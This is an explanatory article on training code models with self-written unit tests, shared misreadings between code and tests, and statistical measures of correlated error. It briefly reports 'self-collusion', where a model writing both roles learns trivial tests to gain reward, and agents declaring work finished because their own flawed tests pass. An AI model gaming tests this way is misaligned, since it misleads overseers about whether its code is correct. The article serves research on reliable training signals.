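# Restoring independence between generated code and generated tests during training

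## What goes wrong when one model writes both the code and its tests?

Large language models learn to write programs partly by trial and error. A model receives a task in ordinary English and writes a program, which a computer runs against a set of tests. Training rewards programs that pass, making the model more likely to write similar ones. Writing good tests by hand takes a lot of work, so several research groups now let the model write the tests too. But software testing has long relied on tests that come from somewhere other than the program, and this removes that safeguard. If the model misunderstands the task, it can make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and training then rewards an incorrect program for passing an incorrect test.

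### Tests, oracles and rewards

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides any test into an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". This is correct, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, but a test can confirm it only if something supplies the right answer. Anyone can look up whether a year is a leap year, but for most real programs nobody knows the answers in advance, and working them out by hand is slow. Testers call this the oracle problem.

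The oracle may be an expected value, a general rule, a reference program or a person. Mughal and Bilal argue that its form matters less than the basis for its verdict. Two tests can have identical text even though one is based on a written specification and the other on a model's guess.

Reinforcement learning turns these verdicts into a training signal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe learning from unit tests as a standard way to improve code models. For each task the model writes a group of programs, 16 in their experiments. A program that passes k of the task's K tests has a pass rate of k/K. Trainers either use the pass rate as the reward or give 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to the rest. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by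 the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes the model more likely to write that program, and a negative result makes it less likely. If every program in the group earned the same reward, nothing changes. Li and colleagues found that the pass rate did not reliably produce better models than the all-or-nothing reward. The choice matters little here, since both rewards depend on the tests' expected values, whether or not those values are correct.

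*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends basing the main reward for code generation on the results of running the code whenever an oracle is available. That condition is hard to meet, since even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question, according to *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

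### A loop that writes its own tests

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the clearest example of a loop with no human tests. One model alternates between writing programs as the coder and writing tests as the tester. For each problem, it samples eight answers in each role. The tester sees only the problem statement, not the programs. The system then runs every program against every test, and the resulting table of passes and failures is the only supervision.

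A selection rule picks the programs that look most trustworthy. The simplest rule picks those that pass the most tests, while others pick groups of programs that agree. The coder gets a reward of 1 for each selected program and 0 for the rest. A test gains a point if a program drawn at random from the selected group passes it, and loses a point if it cannot run. It gains more for rejecting mutants, which are copies of that program with small deliberate changes. This is meant to discourage empty tests that every program passes. Training updates the two roles in alternate steps, then the cycle repeats.

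With the best selection rule, the training loop raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on code-generation benchmarks from 34.7 to 39.8 percent. When Fan and colleagues trained only the coder, on tests that the original model had written beforehand, the score fell to 31.1 percent. But under fixed selection rules, the share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated and sometimes rose as training went on.

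### Following one misreading through the loop

Suppose the task is "count the prices that are at most n". For the list 3, 5, 5, 8 and n = 5, the right answer is 3, because 3 and both 5s qualify. A model that reads "at most n" as "strictly below n" gets 1. This example comes from *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, in which Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted this misreading in a small model. From here on, a *reading* is one interpretation of what a task description asks for.

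In the program, the misreading is a single missing character:

`return sum(p < n for p in prices)`

where the correct version has `p <= n`. In the test, it is a wrong number:

`assert count_at_most([3, 5, 5, 8], 5) == 1`

The computer runs the program, gets 1, compares it with the test's expected value of 1, and reports a pass. This is a shared misreading, meaning that the code and its tests are based on the same wrong interpretation.

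Now suppose seven of the eight programs and seven of the eight tests share the misreading, while one of each is correct. Every wrong program passes seven tests, and the correct program passes one. The simplest selection rule picks the seven wrong programs, which earn 1 each, while the correct program earns 0. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the normalized reward is roughly +0.38 for each wrong program and −2.65 for the correct one. Training therefore strongly discourages the only correct program in the group. Using the pass rate as the reward gives the same normalized rewards.

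The safeguard against empty tests does not help either. Swapping `<` for `<=` is a standard mutation, and here it corrects the faulty program. The test that expects 1 then rejects the corrected program and earns credit for catching a fault.

If the proportions were reversed, the same arithmetic would train the misreading out, which may be part of why such loops improve models overall. If all eight programs shared the misreading, they would all get the same reward and the misreading would stay. Training moves the model toward whichever reading is more common in its own output, and that is the correct reading only when the model already tends toward it.

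Running the programs can't settle which answer is right either, because it only shows what they do. The correct behavior depends on the words "at most", and the loop checks the output against those words only through the model's own reading of them. If someone who had read the task correctly wrote a single test expecting 3, and that test overrode the others, all seven wrong programs would fail.

### How the same mistake gets into both

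Code and tests written by the same model can share a fault in at least two ways. The coder and the tester may independently misread the same sentence in the task description, or the tester may look at the program and copy its behavior into the expected values. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) calls the copying of faults from code into tests "error propagation". The fault is hidden because the tests agree with the code. Hiding the code from the tester prevents this copying, but both may still misread the task in the same way.

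Different models can misread a task in the same way. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, examined 114 programming tasks that all six of their models had failed. One task gives a row of square brackets and asks whether some of them form a balanced sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models, from different developers, treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets are balanced. Any of them might well have made the same mistake when writing tests, although the study did not ask them to write any.

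He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, inserted one misleading sentence into otherwise unchanged task descriptions, showed it to both coder and tester, and used the generated tests to choose among 64 finished programs. Across three sizes of Qwen model, the share of tests containing an input that contradicted the false sentence fell by 9.6 to 18.9 percentage points. With the largest model on one benchmark, the share of tasks where the tests picked a wrong program even though a right one was available rose from under 5 percent to 12 percent. Removing the sentence from only the tester's instructions reduced these failures, which is good evidence that the tests were at fault. The experiment involved no training, and because the researchers supplied the shared mistake, it measures the damage such a mistake does but not how often one arises by itself.

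In *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, models repaired programs after software updates, and on the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, a model's tests caught its own wrong repairs at least as well as they caught other models'. But the models chose only the test inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so a model's misreading could affect the choice of inputs but not the expected outputs.

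The effect of a shared misreading over a long training run is harder to establish. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors in the reward mostly slowed learning. Systematic false acceptances, in which the checker passed a particular kind of wrong answer every time, made some runs stall and others collapse. A shared misreading is also systematic, because it recurs whenever the misread phrase does, and it causes false alarms (correct programs that fail) as well as false acceptances. Similar problems would probably occur with code, but the study tested only arithmetic.

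Models' reliance on their own tests already causes problems outside training. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 successive requests on real software projects. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake, and on average they completed 51 percent of the chains. When an external message told them only that verification had failed, and they had one chance at repair after each failed request, the average rose to 59 percent. These figures cover all kinds of mistakes, not only misreadings.

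### Misreading, slip, weak test and gaming

A wrong program can have other causes, which call for different treatment. For example, a coder might interpret "at most" correctly but write a loop that skips the first price. On the list 3, 5, 5, 8, this program returns 2. The tester, working from the task, expects 3, so the test fails as it should. Self-written tests can be quite good at catching slips like this, because a bug in a loop is unlikely to reappear in an expected value unless the tester has copied it from the code. Such slips are common. Among the 114 failed tasks, Sharifloo and colleagues counted flawed or incomplete algorithms 67 times and tasks mistaken for the wrong kind of problem 45 times, with some tasks showing both.

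A weak test has a correct expected value but an input that does not expose the error. For the list 3, 4, 8 and n = 5, both readings of "at most" give 2, so the wrong program passes a correct test on that list. Fan and colleagues show a real case, in which the untrained model's tests for a list-grouping function tried a one-element list and an ordinary one but never the empty list. More varied inputs fix weak tests but not a shared misreading. The two readings require different outputs for the list 3, 5, 5, 8, which makes it a *distinguishing input*, but a tester that misreads the task will still attach the wrong expected value to it. Exposing the misreading takes both a distinguishing input and an oracle that does not share the misreading.

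Gaming is a different problem because the reward itself causes it. *Code-A1* describes "self-collusion": if one model plays both roles and the tester can see the code, the model can learn to write trivial tests, because the reward it gains for passing code makes up for what it loses for weak tests. *Code-A1* therefore trains two separate models with opposed rewards, one for passing tests and the other for making programs fail. This removes the incentive to collude, but the tester can still misread the task, so a trusted solution overwrites any wrong expected value. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses a single model for both roles and also relies on a trusted solution, counting a test as sound only if that solution produces the expected output. Training loops with a trusted solution are much less exposed to the problem, but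 they need a correct solution for every training task.

All of this assumes that the task has one correct reading. "At most 5" does, since by ordinary convention it includes 5, and a model that excludes 5 is mistaken. But "Count the prices between 3 and 5" doesn't say whether the endpoints count. On the same list, the answer is 3 if they do and 0 if they don't. Sharifloo and colleagues found many failures of this type in one benchmark, where the instructions were vague, the tests were strict, and models failed for making reasonable assumptions. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) goes further and calls it unreasonable to assume that a piece of software has a single true oracle, because engineers may differ on what counts as correct behavior. A more careful or more independent reader can correct a model's misreading of a clear task but can't resolve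 an ambiguous one, so somebody has to decide what was meant.

### Five remedies

Researchers have tried five main ways of making the tests more independent of the code, and each intervenes at a different point.

- Resampling and reprompting keep the same author but change the information in front of it, by asking again, rewording the request or hiding the code.
- Using a different model changes the author, in the hope that the new one makes different mistakes.
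- Property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs, and metamorphic tests, which check how a program's outputs on related inputs should compare, change the form of the test so that nobody has to state an exact expected value.
- A few human-written tests change the author of part of the answer key and bring in information from outside the model, as in the training loop of Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*.
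- Listing a task's possible readings changes the information available, by turning a choice the model made silently into a question, such as whether a price of exactly 5 counts, that a person or a trusted source can answer.

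## How can independence between code and tests be measured?

Two errors are statistically independent when the chance that both occur equals the product of their separate chances. If a coder and a tester each misread 10 percent of tasks, independence means that both misread the same 1 percent. The tester's chance of misreading a task is still 10 percent when the coder has misread it. The joint rate matters because good tests catch the coder's misreading unless the tester shares it.

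The theory dates from the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that such versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and two mathematical models from the same decade explain why.

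### Drawn separately, failing together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who might have written a given program. They defined θ(x) as the share of those programmers whose program gives a wrong output on input x. The same algebra works if we replace the input with a task and the programmers with all the answers a model might give to that task. Then θ is the probability that a single sampled answer misreads the task.

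Suppose one model plays both roles, is equally likely to misread a task in either, and sees only the description when it writes the tests. The code and the tests are then two separate draws. On any one task, both draws contain the misreading with probability θ × θ, exactly as independence requires. Averaged over all tasks, however, the joint rate is

P(both misread) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over tasks and Var is the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from task to task. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every task is equally easy to misread. So two draws can be independent on each task and still fail together across tasks.

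Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25 percent of the time. The true figure is 26 percent, the average of 0.16 and 0.36, only because both coins are tossed under the same condition.

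With language models the spread in θ could be far wider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of tasks contain a misleading phrase, and that the model misreads each of these tasks with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.01. A single sample then misreads 9.9 percent of tasks. If the coder and tester misread tasks independently, both would misread the same task 0.099², or 1.0 percent, of the time. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or 8.1 percent. When the coder misreads a task, the tester has an 82 percent chance of misreading it too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that one failure is evidence that the case is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

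Estimating how many rewarded programs are wrong also requires assuming that each task has only one possible misreading and that every set of tests includes a distinguishing input, so that any difference in reading causes a test to fail. The tests then accept a program when both sides read the task correctly or both misread it. In the illustration, both sides read 88.3 percent of tasks correctly and both misread 8.1 percent, so the tests accept 96.4 percent of programs. Of the accepted programs, 8.4 percent are wrong, compared with 1.2 percent if the errors were independent. If each task had three equally likely misreadings, a wrong program would usually fail a wrong test, and the wrong share of accepted programs would fall to about 3 percent.

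A low error rate does not guarantee independence. In a small made-up example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails 0.58 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

Voting among more samples doesn't necessarily help either. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when more than half of the population fails on an input, adding voters makes the majority vote fail on it more often. In the illustration, a single sample misreads 9.9 percent of tasks, while a majority vote among very many samples would misread 10 percent, because the wrong reading would get the majority on every tempting task.

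If the tester can see the code and copies its behavior, the two draws are no longer separate, and the joint rate can rise to as much as 9.9 percent, the coder's full error rate. Hiding the code would only bring it back down to 8.1 percent.

### Two authors with different weak spots

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own θ, because what is hard for one may be easy for another. For a coder A and a tester B, the joint rate becomes

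P(both misread) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the two authors tend to find the same tasks hard, and negative when tasks that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When both authors have the same θ on every task, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Suppose a second model also misreads 9.9 percent of tasks, in the same pattern, but only half of the tasks that tempt it also tempt the first model. The joint rate falls from 8.1 to 4.1 percent. If no task tempts both, it falls to 0.2 percent, well below the 1.0 percent expected from independent errors. Two models can therefore, in principle, make fewer joint errors than independent models would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and they thought a positive one likely. But they expected different methods to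 have at least somewhat different weak spots, which helps even when the covariance stays positive.

All this assumes that the error rates stay fixed. But a tester with very different weak spots may also misread far more tasks. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a version built by a better method and one built by a worse method can fail together more often than two versions built by the better method.

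### Ratio, correlation and effective votes

The simplest measure of dependence is the observed number of co-failures divided by the number expected if failures were independent. In the illustration, this is 8.1 percent divided by 0.98 percent, or about 8.3. The ratio is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because its maximum depends on the error rates. Two authors who each misread half of all tasks can't have a ratio above 2, even if they misread the same ones, whereas two who each misread 1 percent can reach 100.

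The correlation φ (phi) adjusts for this. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

φ = (P(both) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

φ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two authors err on exactly the same tasks. In the illustration, it is 0.80. φ cannot reach 1 when the two error rates differ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10 and 5 percent, where the joint error rate is 0.5 percent under independence and can be at most 5 percent. At that maximum, φ is only 0.69, so the paper also reports φ as a fraction of the highest value the error rates allow.

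Rearranging the formula splits the joint rate into a part from the error rates, p₁p₂, and a part from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues used this split on pairs of 15 open-weight models that judged whether fixed claims were true. They compared the models' yes-or-no outputs with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Using probes cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from accuracy, since the p₁p₂ part fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points while the correlation part fell only from 4.0 to 3.7. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. A fall in correlation is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works unless the joint rate also falls.

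For more than two judges, researchers often convert the average pairwise correlation ρ into an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of the n correlated ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average φ between models was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6 effective votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature kept the number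 of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. The task was classification, so these numbers may not carry over to code.

A large panel can also inspire false confidence, because adding evaluators with similar biases makes the verdicts much steadier but hardly less biased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) distinguishes random noise, which averages out, from bias, which averages out only to the extent that the evaluators' biases differ. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while their noise falls to 29 percent of a single evaluator's.

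When a loop draws its tests from three or more models, pairwise figures can also miss how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models attempt four tasks. In the first case, models A and B misread the first task, A and C the second, B and C the third, and none the fourth. In the second case, all three misread the first task, and each also misreads a different one of the remaining tasks alone. In both cases every model misreads two tasks and every pair misreads one together, so every pairwise φ is zero. But all three models fail together on none of the tasks in the first case and on 25 percent of them in the second.

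Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues for measuring that rate directly and calls it β. No method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to one model, can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In one test, 18 models all failed the same five of 63 hard programming-contest problems, so β was 7.9 percent. That is about three times what a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted, but with only five such problems, the 95 percent interval for β runs from 2.6 to 17.6 percent. On 79 science questions, at least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple choice, but all the models failed ten of them when they had to produce the answer themselves. A tester that writes an expected value also has to produce an answer, although Chen graded programs, not tests. β also includes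 tasks that the models get wrong in different ways, so it may overstate how often they share one misreading.

### Why false acceptances and false alarms belong together

Measuring only false acceptances can make a useless remedy look perfect, because a tester that rejects every program has none. The same problem arises when measuring only false alarms, since a tester that accepts every program never raises one.

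False acceptances and false alarms are also linked by arithmetic. Suppose there is still only one possible misreading per task and tests always expose it. When the tests contain the misreading, the program either shares it, which gives a false acceptance, or is correct, which gives a false alarm. As shares of all tasks, the two therefore add up to the tester's misreading rate. Making the errors more independent turns false acceptances into false alarms, and only a more accurate tester reduces the total. The table extends the illustration, with a coder and a tester that each misread 9.9 percent of tasks.

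| Tempting tasks | Both misread | Ratio to independence | φ | Accepted programs that are wrong | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both | 8.1% | 8.3 | 0.80 | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Half in common | 4.1% | 4.2 | 0.36 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Independent errors | 1.0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| None in common | 0.2% | 0.2 | −0.09 | 0.2% | 10.8% |

More independence also means that the tests catch more wrong programs, which may well justify rejecting more correct ones. But training withholds reward from the correct programs that the tests reject, and a less accurate tester rejects many more of them. Suppose a new tester has a φ of only 0.3 with the coder but misreads 30 percent of tasks. The joint rate falls from 8.1 to just 7.1 percent, while the share of correct programs rejected rises from 2 to 25 percent.

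A difference in strictness can also look like a difference in independence. Gorbett and colleagues first found that both models in a pair accepted 30.2 percent of false claims, largely because the models tended to answer yes. The figure fell to 13.3 percent when the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each model accepted as many claims as the probe it was compared with. A fair comparison of two testers likewise needs either equal acceptance rates or a measure of both kinds of error, accepting wrong code and rejecting correct code.

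### Looking for dependence without trusted answers

The measures so far require knowing which programs and tests are wrong. A training loop without human-written tests has only a table of which programs pass which tests.

If every sample shares a misreading, every program passes every test, and the table is identical to a perfect model's. The table can also be ambiguous when samples disagree. In the illustration, samples split about nine to one on the tempting tasks, with the majority wrong. A second model could split the same way on the same tasks, but with the majority right. Both models could produce the same passes and failures, so no statistic calculated from the table can distinguish them, even though the joint misreading rate is 8.1 percent for the first and 0.1 percent for the second.

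Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error. If the quality rose by any amount and every judge's error fell by the same amount, the scores would not change. Disagreement between judges therefore measures only the errors they do not share. Finding the shared part requires either outside information about quality or an extra assumption about how the errors behave.

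*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) tests for dependence by assuming that classifiers err independently and calculating each one's accuracy from their verdicts on unlabeled data. When the equations have no solution, or give an accuracy that is a complex number or lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the errors must be dependent. A sensible solution is much weaker evidence of independence, since classifiers that all share a mistake can also produce one.

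Gorbett and colleagues measure shared error with contradictions. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of shared error. After the adjustment for the tendency to answer yes, this bound covered between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' outputs.

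The consistency check misses the errors most like a shared misreading. Suppose the task is to count prices that are at most 5, and a model judges the claims "a price of exactly 5 counts" and "a price of exactly 5 does not count". A confused model might accept both. A model that consistently takes "at most" to mean "below" accepts only the second, and its answers are as consistent as those of a model that has understood the task. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip when two models do it together, and they prove that its frequency cannot be determined from unlabeled verdicts.

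They also trained a detector on the internal activity of both models to pick out shared errors among the claims that both accepted. On data like its training data, it ranked a shared error above a correctly accepted claim about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, the figure dropped to about 65 percent. A probe trained only to recognize true claims did better on familiar data, at 90 percent. Both tools are consistent with Afrin and Shihab's result because they learn from examples that people have labeled true or false. They might help a developer choose which tests to check by hand, but the study used fixed claims, and it is unknown whether the method works on generated tests.

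### What a small audit can establish

A person can estimate an upper limit on the share of accepted programs that misread their task descriptions by checking a fairly small random sample. Suppose the person checks n programs and finds no misreadings. If the true share were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95 percent confidence. For 300 programs, the limit is about 1 percent. A lower limit or higher confidence requires a larger sample. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 trials without a failure.

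Even 50 checks would expose the problem in the illustration. If 8.4 percent of accepted programs are wrong, the chance of finding no wrong programs in 50 is about 1 percent, compared with 55 percent at the independent rate of 1.2 percent. Finding none would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 6 percent.

False alarms occur only among rejected programs, so measuring them requires a second sample, drawn from those programs. To estimate φ, a person grades both the code and the tests for a random sample of tasks. In the illustration, 100 such tasks should include about eight where both are wrong, two where only the code is wrong and two where only the tests are wrong. If the errors were independent, the expected number of tasks with both wrong would be one. A sample of 100 tasks would therefore usually be enough to show strong dependence, though not to measure it precisely.

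The sample should cover many different tasks rather than many programs for a few tasks. Ten programs for each of 30 tasks make 300 checks, but if misreadings within a task correlate at 0.80, as in the illustration, those checks are equivalent to only about 37 independent ones by the formula for effective votes.

The checker can be wrong too. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in the trusted answers look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. A unanimous "misreading" is therefore worth rechecking before it is counted. Afrin and Shihab recommend two sources of truth that are unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as an exact checking program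 and a separate judge.

An audit also describes the model only at the time it is run. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make separately written versions both more reliable and more alike. Training a coder against a tester's verdicts could have a similar effect, because it rewards the coder for agreeing with the tester. Selection adds to the problem, because a system that searches more candidates for the highest score is more likely to pick one whose score is inflated by an error the judges share. A clean audit from before training is therefore weak evidence about the programs that training later rewards, so the audit needs to be repeated on fresh tasks as training continues.

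## Does one model become independent of itself if it is resampled, reprompted or kept from seeing the code?

A developer can keep the same model and, without taking up a person's time, hide the program from the tester, take a vote among several answers, or reword the task. Hiding the code makes the program and its tests separate draws from the model, and voting combines many draws, but neither changes θ, the chance that a single answer rests on a misreading of a given task. Rewording the task might change θ, because another phrasing may be less misleading.

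### Hiding the code from the tester

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much seeing a faulty program reduces a model's ability to write tests that detect the fault. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, discarded those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and for each task chose the remaining program whose fault was hardest to detect. The model then wrote tests, either later in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written from the description alone. Both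 figures are low partly because the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to detect.

All five models showed the gap, which ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. Tests based on both the code and the task description detected only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone, so a model that can see the program seems to rely on it and neglect the description. The researchers also asked the models to summarize the code first, to reason step by step, or to question their own tests, but with the code in view the models still detected 8 to 26 points fewer faults than with the description alone. On one benchmark, even tests based on deliberately vague descriptions detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests based on the full description plus the code.

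Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often the tests used an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution differ. Tests written from the description often used such inputs less frequently than the other tests, yet they detected more faults. Their advantage must therefore come from better expected values, which makes sense if a tester that can see the code copies the code's outputs.

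Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found this copying in real software. They took 318 functions from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a repaired version, and had 11 models write tests for them. They call a test "misguided" if the buggy version passes it and the repaired version fails it, since such a test treats the bug as correct behavior. One function, for example, compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to a StringBuilder (Java's editable form of text) containing the same letters, but the buggy version returns "false". A model that was given this version wrote a test expecting "false".

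Seeing the buggy code also raised the probability that DeepSeek-V3 assigned to misguided tests written by other developers' models. The average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) was −1.21 with the buggy code in view and −1.31 with the repaired code, a difference that makes a 50-token test about 150 times as likely. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72.

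In this experiment the tester had no written task description, so hiding the code left it with only the function's name and surroundings. Zhao and colleagues had the model write a description from the buggy code and gave that description to the tester. The table gives averages across models.

| What the tester saw | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
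| Buggy code, with an instruction to look for bugs | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Buggy code and a model-written description | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Model-written description only | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Description written after an analysis for bugs | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Repaired code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The percentages are small because most tests never exercise the bug. Replacing the code with a description helped, but adding a description alongside the code changed almost nothing. The researchers also checked all 318 descriptions that each of two models wrote after the analysis for bugs, and found that 15 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21 percent of the other model's preserved the bug. Those Gemini descriptions accounted for 24 of the model's 43 functions with a misguided test.

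Both experiments used finished faulty programs, and neither trained a model on the results. Training loops like ZeroCoder already hide the programs from the tester, so if they still reward misreadings, hiding the programs is not enough to prevent it.

### What the tester still gets wrong

Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from specifications alone, with one request from each of 140 projects and eight suites per request. The share of suites that the human developers' correct code passed ranged from 30 percent for GPT-5.6 to 56 percent for Claude Fable 5. A training loop that used such suites with an all-or-nothing reward would withhold the reward from a correct program 44 to 70 percent of the time.

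One bad test is enough to make a whole suite fail correct code, so this doesn't mean that half of the expected values are wrong. If 95 percent of expected values were right and the errors fell at random, correct code would pass a suite of 15 tests only 46 percent of the time. Misreadings also don't account for every failure. Between 11 and 24 percent of the suites could not run at all. The specifications also describe only the behavior that the project's hidden tests check, so a suite may reject the human code over a detail that the specification leaves open.

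The results for the models' own wrong programs look more like shared misreading, which would lead tests to reject correct code and accept wrong code. GPT-5.6's suites rejected the correct human code 70 percent of the time but GPT-5.6's own wrong programs only 51 percent. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 44 and 13 percent. GLM-5.2's suites did better, rejecting 58 percent of the correct code and 84 percent of GLM-5.2's own wrong programs. These comparisons are shaky because each model had wrong programs for only 7 to 20 projects, and the 95 percent interval for Fable 5's 13 percent runs from 1 to 29 percent.

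A larger experiment by Cuadron and Gupta suggests that a fresh conversation doesn't make a model a neutral judge of its own work. Ten models reviewed finished programs with no indication of who had written them. They could see the code, and they could write and run tests. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 each accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected only 14 to 34 percent of their own correct programs, compared with 45 to 61 percent of other models'. A reviewer that reads the specification the same way as the author would explain both results, whereas a failure to notice its own bugs would explain only the first. Claude Opus 5.5 also favored its own wrong programs, by 15 percentage points, but several of the other models showed no clear preference.

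In programming contests, too, most of the problem with self-written tests seems to come from the expected outputs. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran four models' solutions to 200 contest problems on the official tests and on tests each model wrote itself. Pass rates were up to 40 points higher than on the official tests when the model wrote both the inputs and the outputs, but at most 5 points higher when it generated random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs. The inputs differed between the two setups, so the comparison is rough. Self-written tests still had some value, since the models' programs failed some of them.

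### Drawing more samples and voting

Asking the same model again helps only if the new answers contain different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recorded which official tests each wrong program passed (1) or failed (−1), then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of these lists. This similarity equals 1 minus twice the share of tests on which the two programs differ, so programs with identical results score 1. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, and pairs from the same model scored higher still, while human programs varied much more. A score of 0.8 is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because two programs that each fail a random 5 percent of tests already score about 0.81. The contrast with human programs is better evidence, provided that they failed a similar share of tests.

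CodeT, a method from 2023, set the pattern for choosing among many samples without a trusted answer. It runs every generated program against every generated test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. The idea is that correct programs pass more tests and behave alike. A recent successor by Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, gives each group the score

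score = (number of tests passed) × √(number of programs in the group)

and picks a program from the group with the highest score. The square root keeps a large group of mediocre programs from winning on size alone.

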